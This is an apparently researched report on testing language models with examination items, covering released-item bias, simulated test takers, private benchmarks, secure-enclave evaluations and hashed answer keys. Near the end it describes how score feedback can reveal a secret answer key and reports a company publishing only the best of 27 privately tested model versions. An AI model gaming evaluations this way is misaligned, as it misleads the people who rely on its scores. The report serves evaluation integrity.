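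Säuberli and colleagues had to leave out NAEP reading items whose full passage was unavailable for licensing reasons. The remaining passages may include more old texts that are free of copyright and widely available online, which would help a model that had read them in training. They may also include more passages written specially for the test, which a model is less likely to have seen. Nobody can say which effect is larger without knowing the mix of passages.

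Researchers then narrow the selection further by dropping items with images. This almost certainly raises the score of a model that cannot see images. Suppose a fifth of an examination's items have pictures, and a model scores 71 percent on those and 95 percent on the rest, as models did in the Spanish nursing and pharmacy examinations. It would score about 90 percent on the whole examination and 95 percent without the picture items. If a model can read images, whether its score rises or falls depends on how well it reads them.

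Selection can also change a correlation. If the released items vary less in facility than the bank does, the correlation between facility and a model's probabilities will usually be lower. Write u for the standard deviation of facility among released items divided by that in the bank. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter, a correlation of r across the bank becomes

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

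With a u of 0.7, a correlation of 0.40 would fall to about 0.29.

Released items can be easier than live ones, as in the USMLE's Step 3 sample. Outsiders could correct for this if the examining body published the distribution of item difficulty in its bank. Suppose half of the bank's items are easy and half are hard, but 70 percent of the released items are easy. A model that answers 95 percent of the easy items and 75 percent of the hard ones correctly would score 89 percent on the released set. Weighting the two groups equally gives 85 percent, the correct figure for the bank.

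Qiu found that a similar adjustment removed most of a 3-to-4-point bias in the programming scores. The adjustment corrects only for difficulty, so the adjusted score would still be too high if some of the released items were in the model's training data.

### Do public and private items rank models alike?

Some AI benchmarks have a public part and a private part, so their developers can check whether results on the two agree. GIM, a reasoning benchmark from Meta, has 615 public items and 205 private ones. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) used each part separately to estimate the ability of 47 configurations, most of them a model at a particular level of reasoning effort. The two sets of estimates correlated at about 0.97.

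That correlation is high partly because the configurations range from weak to very strong. The median gap between a configuration's public and private abilities was 0.13 logits, and about one in 20 gaps exceeded 0.45. On a typical item where a configuration would be expected to score 50 percent, those gaps amount to about 3 and 11 percentage points. Patel and colleagues advise readers not to make much of differences below about 0.1 logits on their leaderboard, so the choice of items alone could reorder close competitors. (An appendix describes the typical gap as well below one standard error, which does not fit these figures.)

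Most of the leaderboard's 95 percent intervals are about ±0.05 logits, which is probably too narrow. Five AI judges scored each answer, and the standard error formula treats their scores as independent. But the judges mostly agreed, so their five scores form a cluster, much like five questions on one passage. Allowing for this would roughly double the width of the intervals.

*NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, shows similar agreement. Its developers selected 500 private items and 498 public ones by the same method. Thirteen models ranked almost identically on the two sets, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.99.

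We would expect agreement here, because each benchmark's developers built one collection and then divided it. GIM's items were all written for the benchmark, nearly all under the same guidelines, and all 820 were still private when Patel and colleagues ran the models. Their comparison therefore tests whether the split was balanced but cannot test the effect of publication. Private items may also have been public before. In *GreekMMLU*, Zhang, Konomi and colleagues (2026) keep about 23 percent of the questions in each subject private, but they collected their questions from publicly available Greek testing platforms. An examination's retired items differ from its live ones in age, exposure and sometimes quality, and neither the GIM comparison nor the Thai one includes such differences.

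Released and unreleased questions can give different results even when they come from the same collection. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark on using software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Models' public scores minus their private scores ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points. On average, OpenAI's models scored 8.4 points higher on the public tasks, and open-source models 3.8 points higher. If the public tasks were simply easier, these gains should have been about equal. A 4-point lead for an OpenAI model over an open-source one on the public tasks could therefore disappear on the private tasks. *MCP-Atlas* treats the pattern as a reason to look further, not as evidence that any model had memorised the tasks.

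Private items from a different source can change results more. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compares scores on public datasets alone with scores that also include internal datasets. The difference was statistically significant for 30 of 39 models in summarisation and 23 of 39 in question answering. Some of this difference may be a shift shared by all the models, which would not change their ranking.

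Adding the internal data also made the rankings less precise. The share of neighbouring models that could be distinguished fell from 26 to 18 percent in summarisation and from 24 to 5 percent in question answering. Some internal datasets are small, one with only 40 samples, but count as much as public ones with more than 800. So a few typical items can leave more uncertainty than many untypical ones, even if the typical items are closer to what the researcher wants to measure.

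An examination body could test the difference directly by running the same model on its released and live items. If the model scored 90 percent on released items and 85 percent on live ones, the body would need about 680 independent items of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap.

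## Can simulated test takers replace the missing human responses?

Some researchers who have only aggregated human data use language models to generate the missing individual answers. They tell a model to answer as a particular kind of student, repeat this for hundreds of simulated students, and analyse the resulting response matrix as if people had produced it. Most want to estimate how difficult new items are without an expensive pretest. If the answers were realistic enough, outsiders could also use them to study reliability, distractors or DIF. The evidence is mixed but fairly encouraging for estimating difficulty, and much weaker for these other uses because researchers have mostly compared simulated answers with human averages.

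### A simulated class, step by step

Acquaye, Huang and colleagues describe the method in *Take Out Your Calculators*. They wanted to fit an IRT model to NAEP mathematics items, but NAEP publishes only summaries of pupils' answers. They collected 631 multiple-choice items (228 for grade 4, 282 for grade 8 and 121 for grade 12), along with the percentage of real pupils who answered each correctly.

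The researchers prompted the model to answer each item as a pupil in that grade at one of NAEP's four achievement levels: Below Basic, Basic, Proficient or Advanced. The prompt included a definition of the level and the instruction to "completely forget that you are an AI model". A full class had 300 simulated pupils, with 75, 105, 75 and 45 at the four levels, to imitate the usual spread in NAEP. The researchers marked every answer right or wrong and calculated the class's success rate on each item. They then fitted a Rasch model with one difficulty per item and one ability per level, rather than one per pupil.

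They tried ten open-weight models. The best results came from averaging three Gemma models, whose success rates correlated with those of real pupils at 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. The researchers picked these three because they had done best on the same items, so the figures are probably a little too high. Averaging all ten models gave 0.73, 0.72 and 0.74. Asking a model directly what percentage of pupils would succeed gave correlations near zero.

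Models that were weaker at mathematics tended to simulate pupils better. Gemma 2 9B answered 72 percent of the items correctly when answering as itself, and its simulated classes reached correlations of 0.61 to 0.74. Qwen2.5 32B answered 93 percent correctly and reached only 0.51 to 0.62. Acquaye and colleagues suggest that a model can imitate a struggling pupil only if the items are hard for the model too. That may be part of the explanation, but the model family seems to matter as well. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B had similar accuracy (81 and 83 percent), yet Llama's correlations were 0.42 to 0.44 while Gemma's were above 0.70 in every grade.

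The results also depend on the simulated pupils' first names, which should not matter, and nobody knows why. In a class of 50, varying the names raised Gemma 2 9B's correlations from 0.62 to 0.72, from 0.57 to 0.66 and from 0.67 to 0.74, which helped at least as much as enlarging the class to 300. When all 50 pupils had the same name, the grade 12 correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.77 depending on the name.

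The simulated pupils were much less realistic in their mistakes. Their most popular wrong answer matched the real pupils' on only 31 to 47 percent of items, depending on the model. On items with four options, a random choice among the three wrong options would match 33 percent of the time, so the weakest models did no better than chance on such items. The reported chance rate of 25 percent is too low because it counts the correct answer as a possible wrong answer.

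The method also did worse on questions from Eedi, a British platform for mathematics practice. On 150 items, Gemma 2 9B's simulated success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.31. That was slightly better than two models trained specifically to predict difficulty (0.20 and 0.28), but less than half its correlation on NAEP in most grades.

### Can a strong model act as a weak student?

Li and colleagues tested more than 20 models on medical licensing items, Cambridge reading items and two sets of SAT items. They told each model to answer as a weak, average or strong student, and compared its accuracy with and without the role. The role typically changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. When GPT-4o was told to answer as a weak student, its accuracy on the medical items rose from 95.2 to 96.0 percent.

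They also fitted a Rasch model to the whole pool's answers, treating each AI model as a test taker. The resulting difficulty estimates correlated with human difficulty at 0.13 for the medical items, about 0.3 for the two sets of reading items and 0.39 for SAT mathematics. Of the third of medical items that people found hardest, 70 percent were answered correctly by more than 90 percent of the models. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2024 study that also pooled different models and reached a similar correlation, 0.35, on questions from a database course.

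These results do not flatly contradict the NAEP study. Li and colleagues told the models little about what a weak student is like, because they wanted to know whether the models could work that out. The NAEP prompts described what pupils at each level can do, and most of the models in that study were smaller. No experiment has separated the effect of prompt detail from that of model size, but a more detailed description does seem to help.

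Brant and colleagues offer less direct evidence from ENEM, the Brazilian examination. Their ten models rated the difficulty of 1,031 items from 1 to 10 rather than playing students, and the researchers converted Inep's official difficulty parameters to the same scale. With each model's best prompt, the correlation between its ratings and official difficulty ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. Every model underestimated the items' difficulty, most by about 1 point, GPT-4o by 1.8 and o3 by about 3. Giving every item the average difficulty would have produced a smaller typical error (1.19 points) than any model achieved (1.40 at best).

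The size of the underestimate depends partly on the conversion, since a model's "5" may not mean the same as the researchers' 5. Adding a constant to every rating would remove the underestimate but would not change the low correlations. The researchers also tested four of the models with prompts that named one of seven countries, and the ratings shifted only slightly and inconsistently. A model that cannot adjust its estimate to a different population may also have trouble answering as a member of that population would.

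### What a match with averages leaves untested

Even if simulated pupils matched the facility of every NAEP item exactly, their answers might not go together as real pupils' answers do.

In *Psychometric Alignment*, He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024) took real answers from Eedi and shuffled each student's right and wrong answers among the items. Every student kept the same total score, but the item difficulties calculated from the shuffled answers barely correlated with the original ones (0.07). Matching the distribution of scores therefore does not show that simulated students find the same items hard as real students do.

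Simulated pupils can match real pupils' facilities (the success rate on each item) and still be useless for studying reliability or discrimination. If the answers of the 300 simulated pupils in a grade 12 class were randomly reassigned among them, separately for each item, every item would keep its success rate, so the published correlation of 0.82 with real pupils would not change. But pupils labelled Advanced would do no better on average than those labelled Below Basic.

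Fitting a Rasch model does not solve this. When every simulated pupil answers every item, the Rasch difficulties put the items in the same order as the success rates, so their agreement with real difficulty is not additional evidence. Acquaye and colleagues show that estimated ability rises from Below Basic to Advanced, which rules out a class as muddled as the shuffled one. This shows that the models followed the prompt, but not that simulated pupils at the same level differ from each other as real pupils do.

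Some real pupils at the Basic level are good at geometry and bad at fractions, and others are the opposite. Simulated pupils at that level can hardly differ in this way unless their prompts differ. The model answers one item at a time, and without names or other identifiers, all the Basic pupils in a grade get the same prompt. One could swap their answers to any item without changing anything meaningful.

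Other methods set in advance how answers relate to one another. In *Field-Testing Multiple-Choice Questions With AI Examinees*, Maeda (2024) trained 61 language models to answer English grammar items, each representing a test taker with a fixed ability between −3 and 3. The models were trained on 396 items with human-calibrated parameters. Their predicted probabilities of a correct answer correlated at 0.82 with the human probabilities, though Maeda found the method less accurate than using data from real examinees. Because the training targets came from an IRT model with a single ability, these answers have much the same limits as answers simulated from item parameters.

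In 2025, Srivatsa and colleagues complained that earlier simulations "produce only aggregate correlations". But the Cambridge dataset includes discrimination, an aggregated statistic that is more demanding than facility. Chen and colleagues treated their 42 models, each with four prompts, as 168 simulated test takers, and calculated each item's correlation with the score on the other items at the same level. These values had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with human discrimination. Most of that correlation came from differences between models, and little from prompts telling a model to be a weak or strong candidate.

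An outsider might also want to use simulated test takers to check whether a model's errors resemble human errors. If the simulated test takers are language models too, the outsider is partly comparing one language model with another. Säuberli and colleagues found that models resemble one another more than they resemble people, so the model under test would probably look more human than it is.

### Two comparisons with individual human answers

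*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* comes closest to testing whole answer patterns on an examination. The study used the public answers of 536 middle-school students to 15 fraction-subtraction problems. It divided fraction subtraction into five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number. A student's profile records which of the five they have mastered, so there are 32 possible profiles. A prompt described one student's profile and asked the model to predict that student's answers to all 15 problems at once.

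They compared three conditions: no profile in the prompt, a random profile for each simulated student, and profiles in the proportions estimated for the real students. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| | No profile | Random profiles | Human proportions | Real students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with human difficulty | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.89 | |
| Typical error in facility | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.09 | |
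| Different patterns of right and wrong answers | 5 | 133 | 56 | 267 |
| Share with the most common pattern | 64% | 22% | 33% | 10% |

The first condition consisted of 536 requests for the answers of "a typical student", so its lack of variety is not surprising. In the other two conditions, moving from random profiles to human proportions more than halved the error in facility, but it also cut the number of different patterns from 133 to 56, further from the 267 in the human data. Someone who saw only the averages would have concluded that the simulation had become more realistic in every way.

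The third condition also used individual human answers to estimate how common each profile was, so the researchers call it an upper bound. They suggest that experts or earlier groups of students could supply the proportions instead. As tested, though, the most accurate version needs the data it is supposed to replace. The number of patterns is also only a rough check, since two groups could produce equally many patterns and share none of them. The researchers leave reliability and the number of abilities to later work.

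The other comparison used a survey, which has no correct answers for a model to suppress. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong took 14 questions on which 6,245 Korean adults had rated their own digital skills. They gave the same questions to a model playing 1,300 people with matching age, education, region and sex. The standard deviation of the simulated abilities was 0.62 times the human one for computer skills and 0.73 times for mobile devices. People chose the lowest of the four answers 21 percent of the time for computer skills and 14 percent for mobile devices, while the model chose it less than 1 percent of the time.

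Yet Cronbach's alpha, a general form of KR-20, was 0.94 for both sets of simulated answers, compared with 0.97 and 0.94 for people. Alpha depends on a ratio of variances, and both variances had shrunk by similar proportions. So even a statistic that depends on how answers go together can be similar for simulated and real people when the simulation leaves out the least skilled people altogether. Giving the model more information about each person did not fix this. Among simulated people described as not having used the internet in the past month, 17 percent of answers about computer skills were in the lowest category, compared with 78 percent among real people who reported the same.

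### Where a proper test could be run

Eedi is one candidate, because its public data include both questions and each student's chosen answers. Krishnan and Savelka (2026), in *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling*, used almost 1.4 million answers that 4,918 students gave to 948 questions. They sorted the students into five groups with different strengths and had a model estimate how each group would answer. The estimates helped explain 69 percent of the variation in item difficulty. But like He-Yueya and colleagues and the NAEP researchers, who also had individual Eedi answers, they checked their simulation only against the difficulty or facility of items. About 70 percent of the cells in their response matrix are empty, which makes pairs of items harder to study.

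ENEM would be better because each subject test has 45 items, and the text, official parameters and individual answers are all public. *A new avenue for Bayesian inference with INLA* (2022) fitted an IRT model to the answers of 24,956 candidates from one city in just over six minutes, so the size of the data is not an obstacle. Human sciences would be the most convenient subject, since only 13 percent of its items in Brant and colleagues' collection rely on visual material.

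A researcher could split the real candidates into two random halves and calculate, for each of the 990 pairs of items, the share who got both right. The agreement between the halves would show how well a perfect simulation could do. The researcher should also compare the real candidates with answers drawn from Inep's published parameters without a language model. If simulated candidates came no closer to the real ones than those answers did, the language model would have added nothing to the parameters. Surveys suggest this could happen. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, two simple statistical generators scored about 0.82 on a measure of resemblance to human respondents, while the best language model scored 0.70.

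No study appears to have run this test on ENEM.

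## How can a model be tested on questions that stay secret, and who can check the result?

An examination body has both the live items and the candidates' answers to them, so it can test a model without substitutes for either. Outsiders then have to decide how far to trust the result. If a body reports that a model answered 180 of 200 live items correctly, "reproducing" that result could mean any of three things.

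Rerunning the analysis means scoring the model's saved answers against the key again. The total should be exactly 180, and any other number points to a scoring error. Repeating the test means giving the same 200 items to the same model. The total might be 178 or 183, because outputs vary, but a total of 150 would suggest a mistake in the original test. Confirming the finding means testing the model on other items, to see whether the result depended on the first 200. If both sets are random draws from the bank, chance alone could easily make the two scores differ by up to 6 percentage points.

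After a company withdraws a model, outsiders cannot repeat the test even with the questions, but they can still rerun the analysis if they have the model's saved answers.

### Studies inside examination bodies

Xiong and colleagues wanted to predict how difficult an examination item would be for candidates without pretesting it. They used 528 items from the PANCE, the American certification examination for physician assistants. Two of the three researchers work for the National Commission on Certification of Physician Assistants (NCCPA), which runs the examination.

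Six open-weight models judged which of two items fewer candidates would answer correctly. The researchers used 10,680 pairs of PANCE items, with every item in at least 40 pairs, and presented each pair in both orders. They then used the Bradley-Terry model to turn these judgements into one difficulty score, s, per item. It gives the probability that a judge calls item i harder than item j as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

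This is the Rasch formula with a second item in place of the person. The best judge, Gemma 4 31B, was right about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With 10 to 15 comparisons per item, most models reached about 95 percent of the correlation they reached with 40.

The researchers combined these scores with direct difficulty ratings, signals from 13 models' own answers, and simple features such as question length. They fitted the combination to 370 items and tested it on the other 158. Predicted and actual difficulty had a rank correlation of .494, with a 95 percent interval of .37 to .61. On 201 retired USMLE items, the best combination reached .447, with an interval of .33 to .55. The simple features alone reached .100 on the first set and .228 on the USMLE items. The .494 and .447 figures are probably slightly too high, because each is the best result from eight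 combinations. The researchers consider correlations of this size too low to replace pretesting, but useful as extra information when few candidates have answered an item.

The 13 models answered the items, but the paper reports only how their answers relate to difficulty, not how many were right, so neither figure is an examination score.

The researchers recommend open-weight models partly because examination bodies often cannot send secure items to a commercial service. They ran theirs on a university's platform without sending anything to outside companies. For comparison, they also had Claude Opus 5 rate the 158 test items through Anthropic's commercial service, with NCCPA's approval. In a companion study, *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026), the same team (Xiong, Walker and Jiang) asked Claude Opus 5 to describe what separates hard items from easy ones, and tested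 whether the description helped models judge difficulty.

| | Prediction study | Companion study |
|---|---|---|
| 370 training items | Open-weight models only | Claude Opus 5, with keys and measured difficulties |
| 158 test items | Open-weight models and Claude Opus 5 | Seven open-weight models and five commercial ones, from Anthropic and OpenAI |

Across the two studies, all 528 items therefore went to at least one commercial service. The companion paper also describes four PANCE items in enough detail to reveal the answers. The harm depends on whether the items were still in use and whether the companies kept the text, neither of which the prediction study reports.

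Outsiders can check the USMLE half of the prediction study by requesting the items, using the published prompts and repeating the test that produced the .447. Only NCCPA, or people it admits, can check the PANCE half, which produced the .494. Outsiders can still learn something about the PANCE half from the USMLE half, because the researchers used the same method for both and comparing pairs was the best single signal in each.

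The College Board, which runs the SAT, has far more data. In a study there, *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities*, Ormerod and Kim (2026) used 4,848 mathematics items and 13.88 million answers. They divided students into 20 ability bands and trained two small open-weight models to predict how often students in each band would choose each option. They then fitted item parameters to the predictions. On 730 test items, the larger model's difficulty values correlated with the calibrated ones at 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the better of two conventional methods. The correlations were lower for guessing (0.48) and discrimination (0.31).

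The 0.85 does not show that this method is better than the one used for the PANCE, because the College Board model learned from 3,633 items with an average of nearly 2,900 answers each, and the two studies cover different subjects. Ormerod and Kim kept the test items' templates out of training, which prevents near-copies from inflating the result. But the 730 test items came from only 146 templates, so they provide less information than 730 unrelated items would. If results on items from the same template correlated at 0.5, the 730 items would provide about as much information as 243 unrelated ones.

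Both models are small enough to run on a local machine, so an examination body can use this method without sending its items to anyone. But Ormerod and Kim publish only their prompts and summary tables, so outsiders cannot rerun the analysis or repeat the test. Another examination body could try the method on its own items and answers. The College Board could also release the trained model for use on new items, but models sometimes reproduce text from their training data, which could expose the secret items. That risk may be lower here because training rewarded only the probabilities of the four answer letters, but the College Board would have to test this before releasing the model.

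### Items under licence

Cambridge University Press & Assessment gives its reading items to researchers who accept a licence and fill in a short form. They may use the items for non-commercial research, on models they run themselves or through commercial services that do not keep the data for training. They may not pass any part of the dataset on, even to someone who has signed the same licence. They may publish results and excerpts of under 100 words, but need Cambridge's approval before releasing models or data statistics derived from the dataset.

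Anyone who registers can therefore repeat a test on the same items. Rerunning someone else's analysis may be harder, because a table of one model's answers to every item could count as a derived statistic, and a careful researcher would ask before publishing it. The arrangement relies heavily on honesty, since the form requires little more than a name and a title.

Because of the ban on sharing, the research teams that counted different numbers of items cannot exchange copies to find out why. They could instead compare hashes, which are short codes that a program computes from a file. With a good hash function, nobody can work backwards from the code to the file, and any change to the file gives a completely different code, so two teams with the same hash have the same version.

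### A test inside an enclave

An examination body can download an open-weight model and test it on its own computers without sending the items to anyone else. Commercial models are harder to test privately because the company will not share the model and the examination body does not want to share the items. One way around this is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read them.

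On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report, describe a procedure with six steps:

1. The company prepares the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the prompts and any scoring code.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud provider's machine. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
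3. Both ask the enclave for an attestation, which is a signed hash of the software it is running. The signing key comes from secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip. Both sides compare the hash with that of the software they agreed to use.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each side can upload a dummy model or test for the other to practise on.
5. Both upload their real material over encrypted connections and review each other's code. Either may hide parts of its code if a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
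6. After both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side they chose.

The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that newer ones have since surpassed. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, supplied prompts on subjects such as cyberattacks and self-harm from a reserve that no model had processed. AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, encrypted the prompts, then decrypted the model's outputs and judged them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. The report gives no scores for either test. Encryption increased the computing required by less than 5 percent, and the main obstacle was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

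A 2024 trial used the same basic design, but with GPT-2, which had long been public, and five rows of test data. The 2026 pilot was the first in which both sides had confidential material to protect.

The evaluator still has to trust several people and companies. If the secrets in the chips leak, or a manufacturer misuses the keys it certifies them with, an attestation proves nothing. The check in step 5 was also incomplete because Gemini runs partly on proprietary code that AVERI could not fully inspect, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders cannot rebuild the exact version and compare its hash, because building it requires private signing keys.

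Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. The design assumes that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer will not work together against the user. Here the cloud provider also owned the model, which made it the one party that was not supposed to see the prompts. Google also controls physical access to the machines, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from June 2026, reports that the trend has been to give up resistance to physical attacks in exchange for speed. Trask and colleagues write that someone who inspected the memory would find only encrypted data, but that does not rule out every physical attack. None of this is evidence that Google saw the prompts, but an evaluator who distrusted Google would have reason to ask for another cloud provider and an independent verifier.

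An earlier design, *Attestable Audits* (2025), gives outsiders more to check. Anyone can rebuild the test environment and verify that a reported score belongs to the model the auditors tested. Its developers tried it on ordinary processors with a heavily compressed model, using 500 prompts from each of three safety benchmarks. Such a check would also help with the Google design, where attesting the software does not by itself show that the uploaded model is the one customers use.

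None of these tests used an examination bank. An examination body that put its questions in an enclave could keep them from the model's owner and repeat the test whenever the owner supplied the same model again. Other researchers would still have to trust that the questions were good and the answer key was correct.

### Hidden items and hidden answers

Most private benchmarks use a simpler arrangement, in which the developers keep the items, test the models themselves and publish the scores. In *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape*, Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues (2025) divide benchmarks into four types: those that are fully public, those that withhold only the answers, those open to researchers on request and those closed to outsiders.

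*M-GATE*, the test of grammar and translation, has a public leaderboard of 53 models and private items. The items are kept off the web, but the companies whose models are tested still receive them. Where a company offers terms that forbid training on the items or storing them, the developers use those terms. Some companies offer no such terms, and the developers never replace the items, so the items become more exposed with every test.

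They argue that the damage is limited because they send the sentences without the answers. Half of the grammar items contain an error, and a company that kept the items would need professional linguists to tell which ones. Withholding the answers would protect an examination body less, because a doctor can work out the answers to most medical questions, and a candidate benefits from seeing a question in advance even without the answer.

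The developers have published their methods in enough detail for another team to write a comparable set of items and see whether the results hold. This is valuable, but it is a weak check on the original scores. If the second team got a different result, it would not know whether the first team had made a mistake or the two sets of items differed in difficulty.

In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) object that private tests run by a trusted third party make independent verification harder. They propose releasing questions in a form that models can answer but not learn from. Before a model writes its answer, it converts the question into a large set of numbers. A developer could publish those numbers instead of the text, and a model could use them to write its answer, but ordinary training would not work because it needs the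 text.

The numbers from one model do not work in another, so evaluators would have to translate them, and the proposal relies on early research into how to do that. The proposal would also fail if someone found a practical way to reconstruct the text from the numbers. An examination body could not make the items secret again after that, so it would need strong evidence that reconstruction was impractical before it released the numbers for live items.

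An older approach is to publish the questions but hide the answers. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, designed it for dangerous subjects such as bioterrorism, where publishing the correct answers would be harmful. Experts hash their answers and publish only the resulting codes. Anyone can then repeat the test by hashing a model's answer in the same way and checking whether the codes match.

The method needs answers with one exact wording, such as the standard name of a chemical, because changing a single letter changes the hash. The answers must also be hard to guess. Bricman suggests a deliberately slow hash function that takes about a minute per attempt on one processor core. This would seriously hinder someone testing millions of possible answers, but a multiple-choice item has only four, so someone could find the key to 40 such items in about two hours. Hashed answers are therefore unsuitable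 for most examinations, and the method would expose the questions anyway.

### How scores give away the key

An organiser can also reveal the answers by scoring too many attempts. Suppose the questions are public, the key is secret, and participants can submit answers and receive only a total score. Bricman points out that a participant can then find out whether an answer was correct by changing it, resubmitting, and checking whether the total rises, falls or stays the same. For 40 four-option items, about 80 submissions would be enough to work out the whole key.

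Organisers usually limit how many times each team can submit in a day or month. At five submissions a month, working out those 40 answers would take well over a year, unless the team opened several accounts. Some organisers also round the scores, which hides the effect of many single-answer changes, but a team can get around this by changing several answers at once. Others report scores on only part of the test and keep the rest for a final ranking.

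Secret questions make this attack much harder, because participants submit a model and cannot choose its individual answers. They can still submit many versions and publish the luckiest result. Trask and colleagues cite a company that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on answers, and published the one that did best. Suppose each of 27 versions would score 85 percent on the whole question bank but is tested on only 200 items. If their errors were unrelated, the best version would score about 90 percent on average. Real versions of one model tend to miss the same items, so the gain would be smaller. An organiser can prevent this selection by publishing the score of every version it tests.

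The table shows who can make each kind of check under the arrangements described so far.

| | Rerun the analysis | Repeat the test on the same items | Confirm on other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study inside an examination body | The body, and others if it publishes the model's answers | The body | Bodies with similar data |
| Licensed items | The researchers, and others if the owner approves | Anyone who registers | Anyone with similar items |
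| Enclave | Whoever received the outputs | Both parties, if they agree again | Other evaluators, if the company agrees |
| Hidden items, public scores | The organisers | The organisers | Anyone who writes a comparable set |
| Public questions, hashed answers | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone who writes similar questions |

### What a body can publish without the items

An examination body that tests models on live items can publish a table of the models' answers, with one row for each run of each model and one column for each item, identified only by a number. Outsiders could then recount the scores, calculate margins of error and compare two models item by item. The item numbers should be random so that they don't reveal an item's place in the bank or on a test form.

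Such a table can also reveal errors in the key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 benchmark items. Stronger models normally match the key more often than weaker ones, but less often when the key is wrong. Land and Bikel measured which of these two patterns fitted each item better and ranked the items accordingly. GPT-5.4, another AI model, combined the judgements of several strong models and classified 95 percent of the 200 most suspicious items as having a wrong key. That figure is less certain than one from a review by human experts would be.

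One model in the same table agreed with the answer key on 78 percent of the items whose key appeared to be wrong, compared with 38 percent for similar models. It may have trained on those items or on closely related data, though its answers alone cannot prove this.

An examination body would need to test many models before outsiders could use this method, and someone with access to the text would still have to confirm each suspected error. The method also has less to analyse when the models are strong. Land and Bikel had to drop 8 percent of their items because all the generative models gave the same answer, and the share would be much higher on an examination that most models find easy. However, if every model disagrees with the key, that is a reason to review the item.

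Publishing which option a model chose, as well as whether it was right, lets outsiders see whether two models make the same mistakes. But it also reveals the answer key, which could help candidates if someone matched the anonymous numbers to real questions. The body can reduce the risk by relabelling the options at random for each item, in the same way for every model.

The prompts and settings are safe to publish if they contain no live items. Vintar and colleagues recommend giving the exact prompts and settings such as temperature, and releasing the test code where possible. Outsiders can then try the same procedure on released items and see what the model was told. The College Board's published prompt, for example, includes the correct answer. A reader who saw only the correlation of 0.85 might assume the model had to find the answer itself. A body should also state whether the model could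 search the web and how many attempts it had.

If the body also publishes item parameters under the same anonymous numbers, outsiders can estimate the AI model's ability on the human scale and check whether it makes errors on the same questions a person would. With standard errors for the parameters, and ideally the correlations between them, outsiders can include calibration error in the margin of error around that estimate. These figures describe human responses only as the fitted IRT model represents them, so some checks would need further tables of human data.

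Finally, the body can publish a hash of the items and their answer key before it runs the test, and it should have a third party, such as a journal or a public registry, record the date. When it retires the items years later, it can release the file so that anyone can compute the hash and confirm that nothing has changed. An auditor given access before then can make the same check.

The body should add a long random number to the file before hashing it and keep that number secret until release. Otherwise, someone selling a leaked copy could prove it was genuine by computing the hash. If the body will retire the items at different times, it can hash each one separately, with its own random number, and publish the list of hashes.

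Publishing the hash before the test makes it harder to choose the items after seeing the results. If the body publishes it only afterwards, it could have dropped the items on which the model did badly, and the hash would still match. Even when the hash is published beforehand, a match does not show that the items represent the bank, that the key is correct or that the model gave the reported answers.
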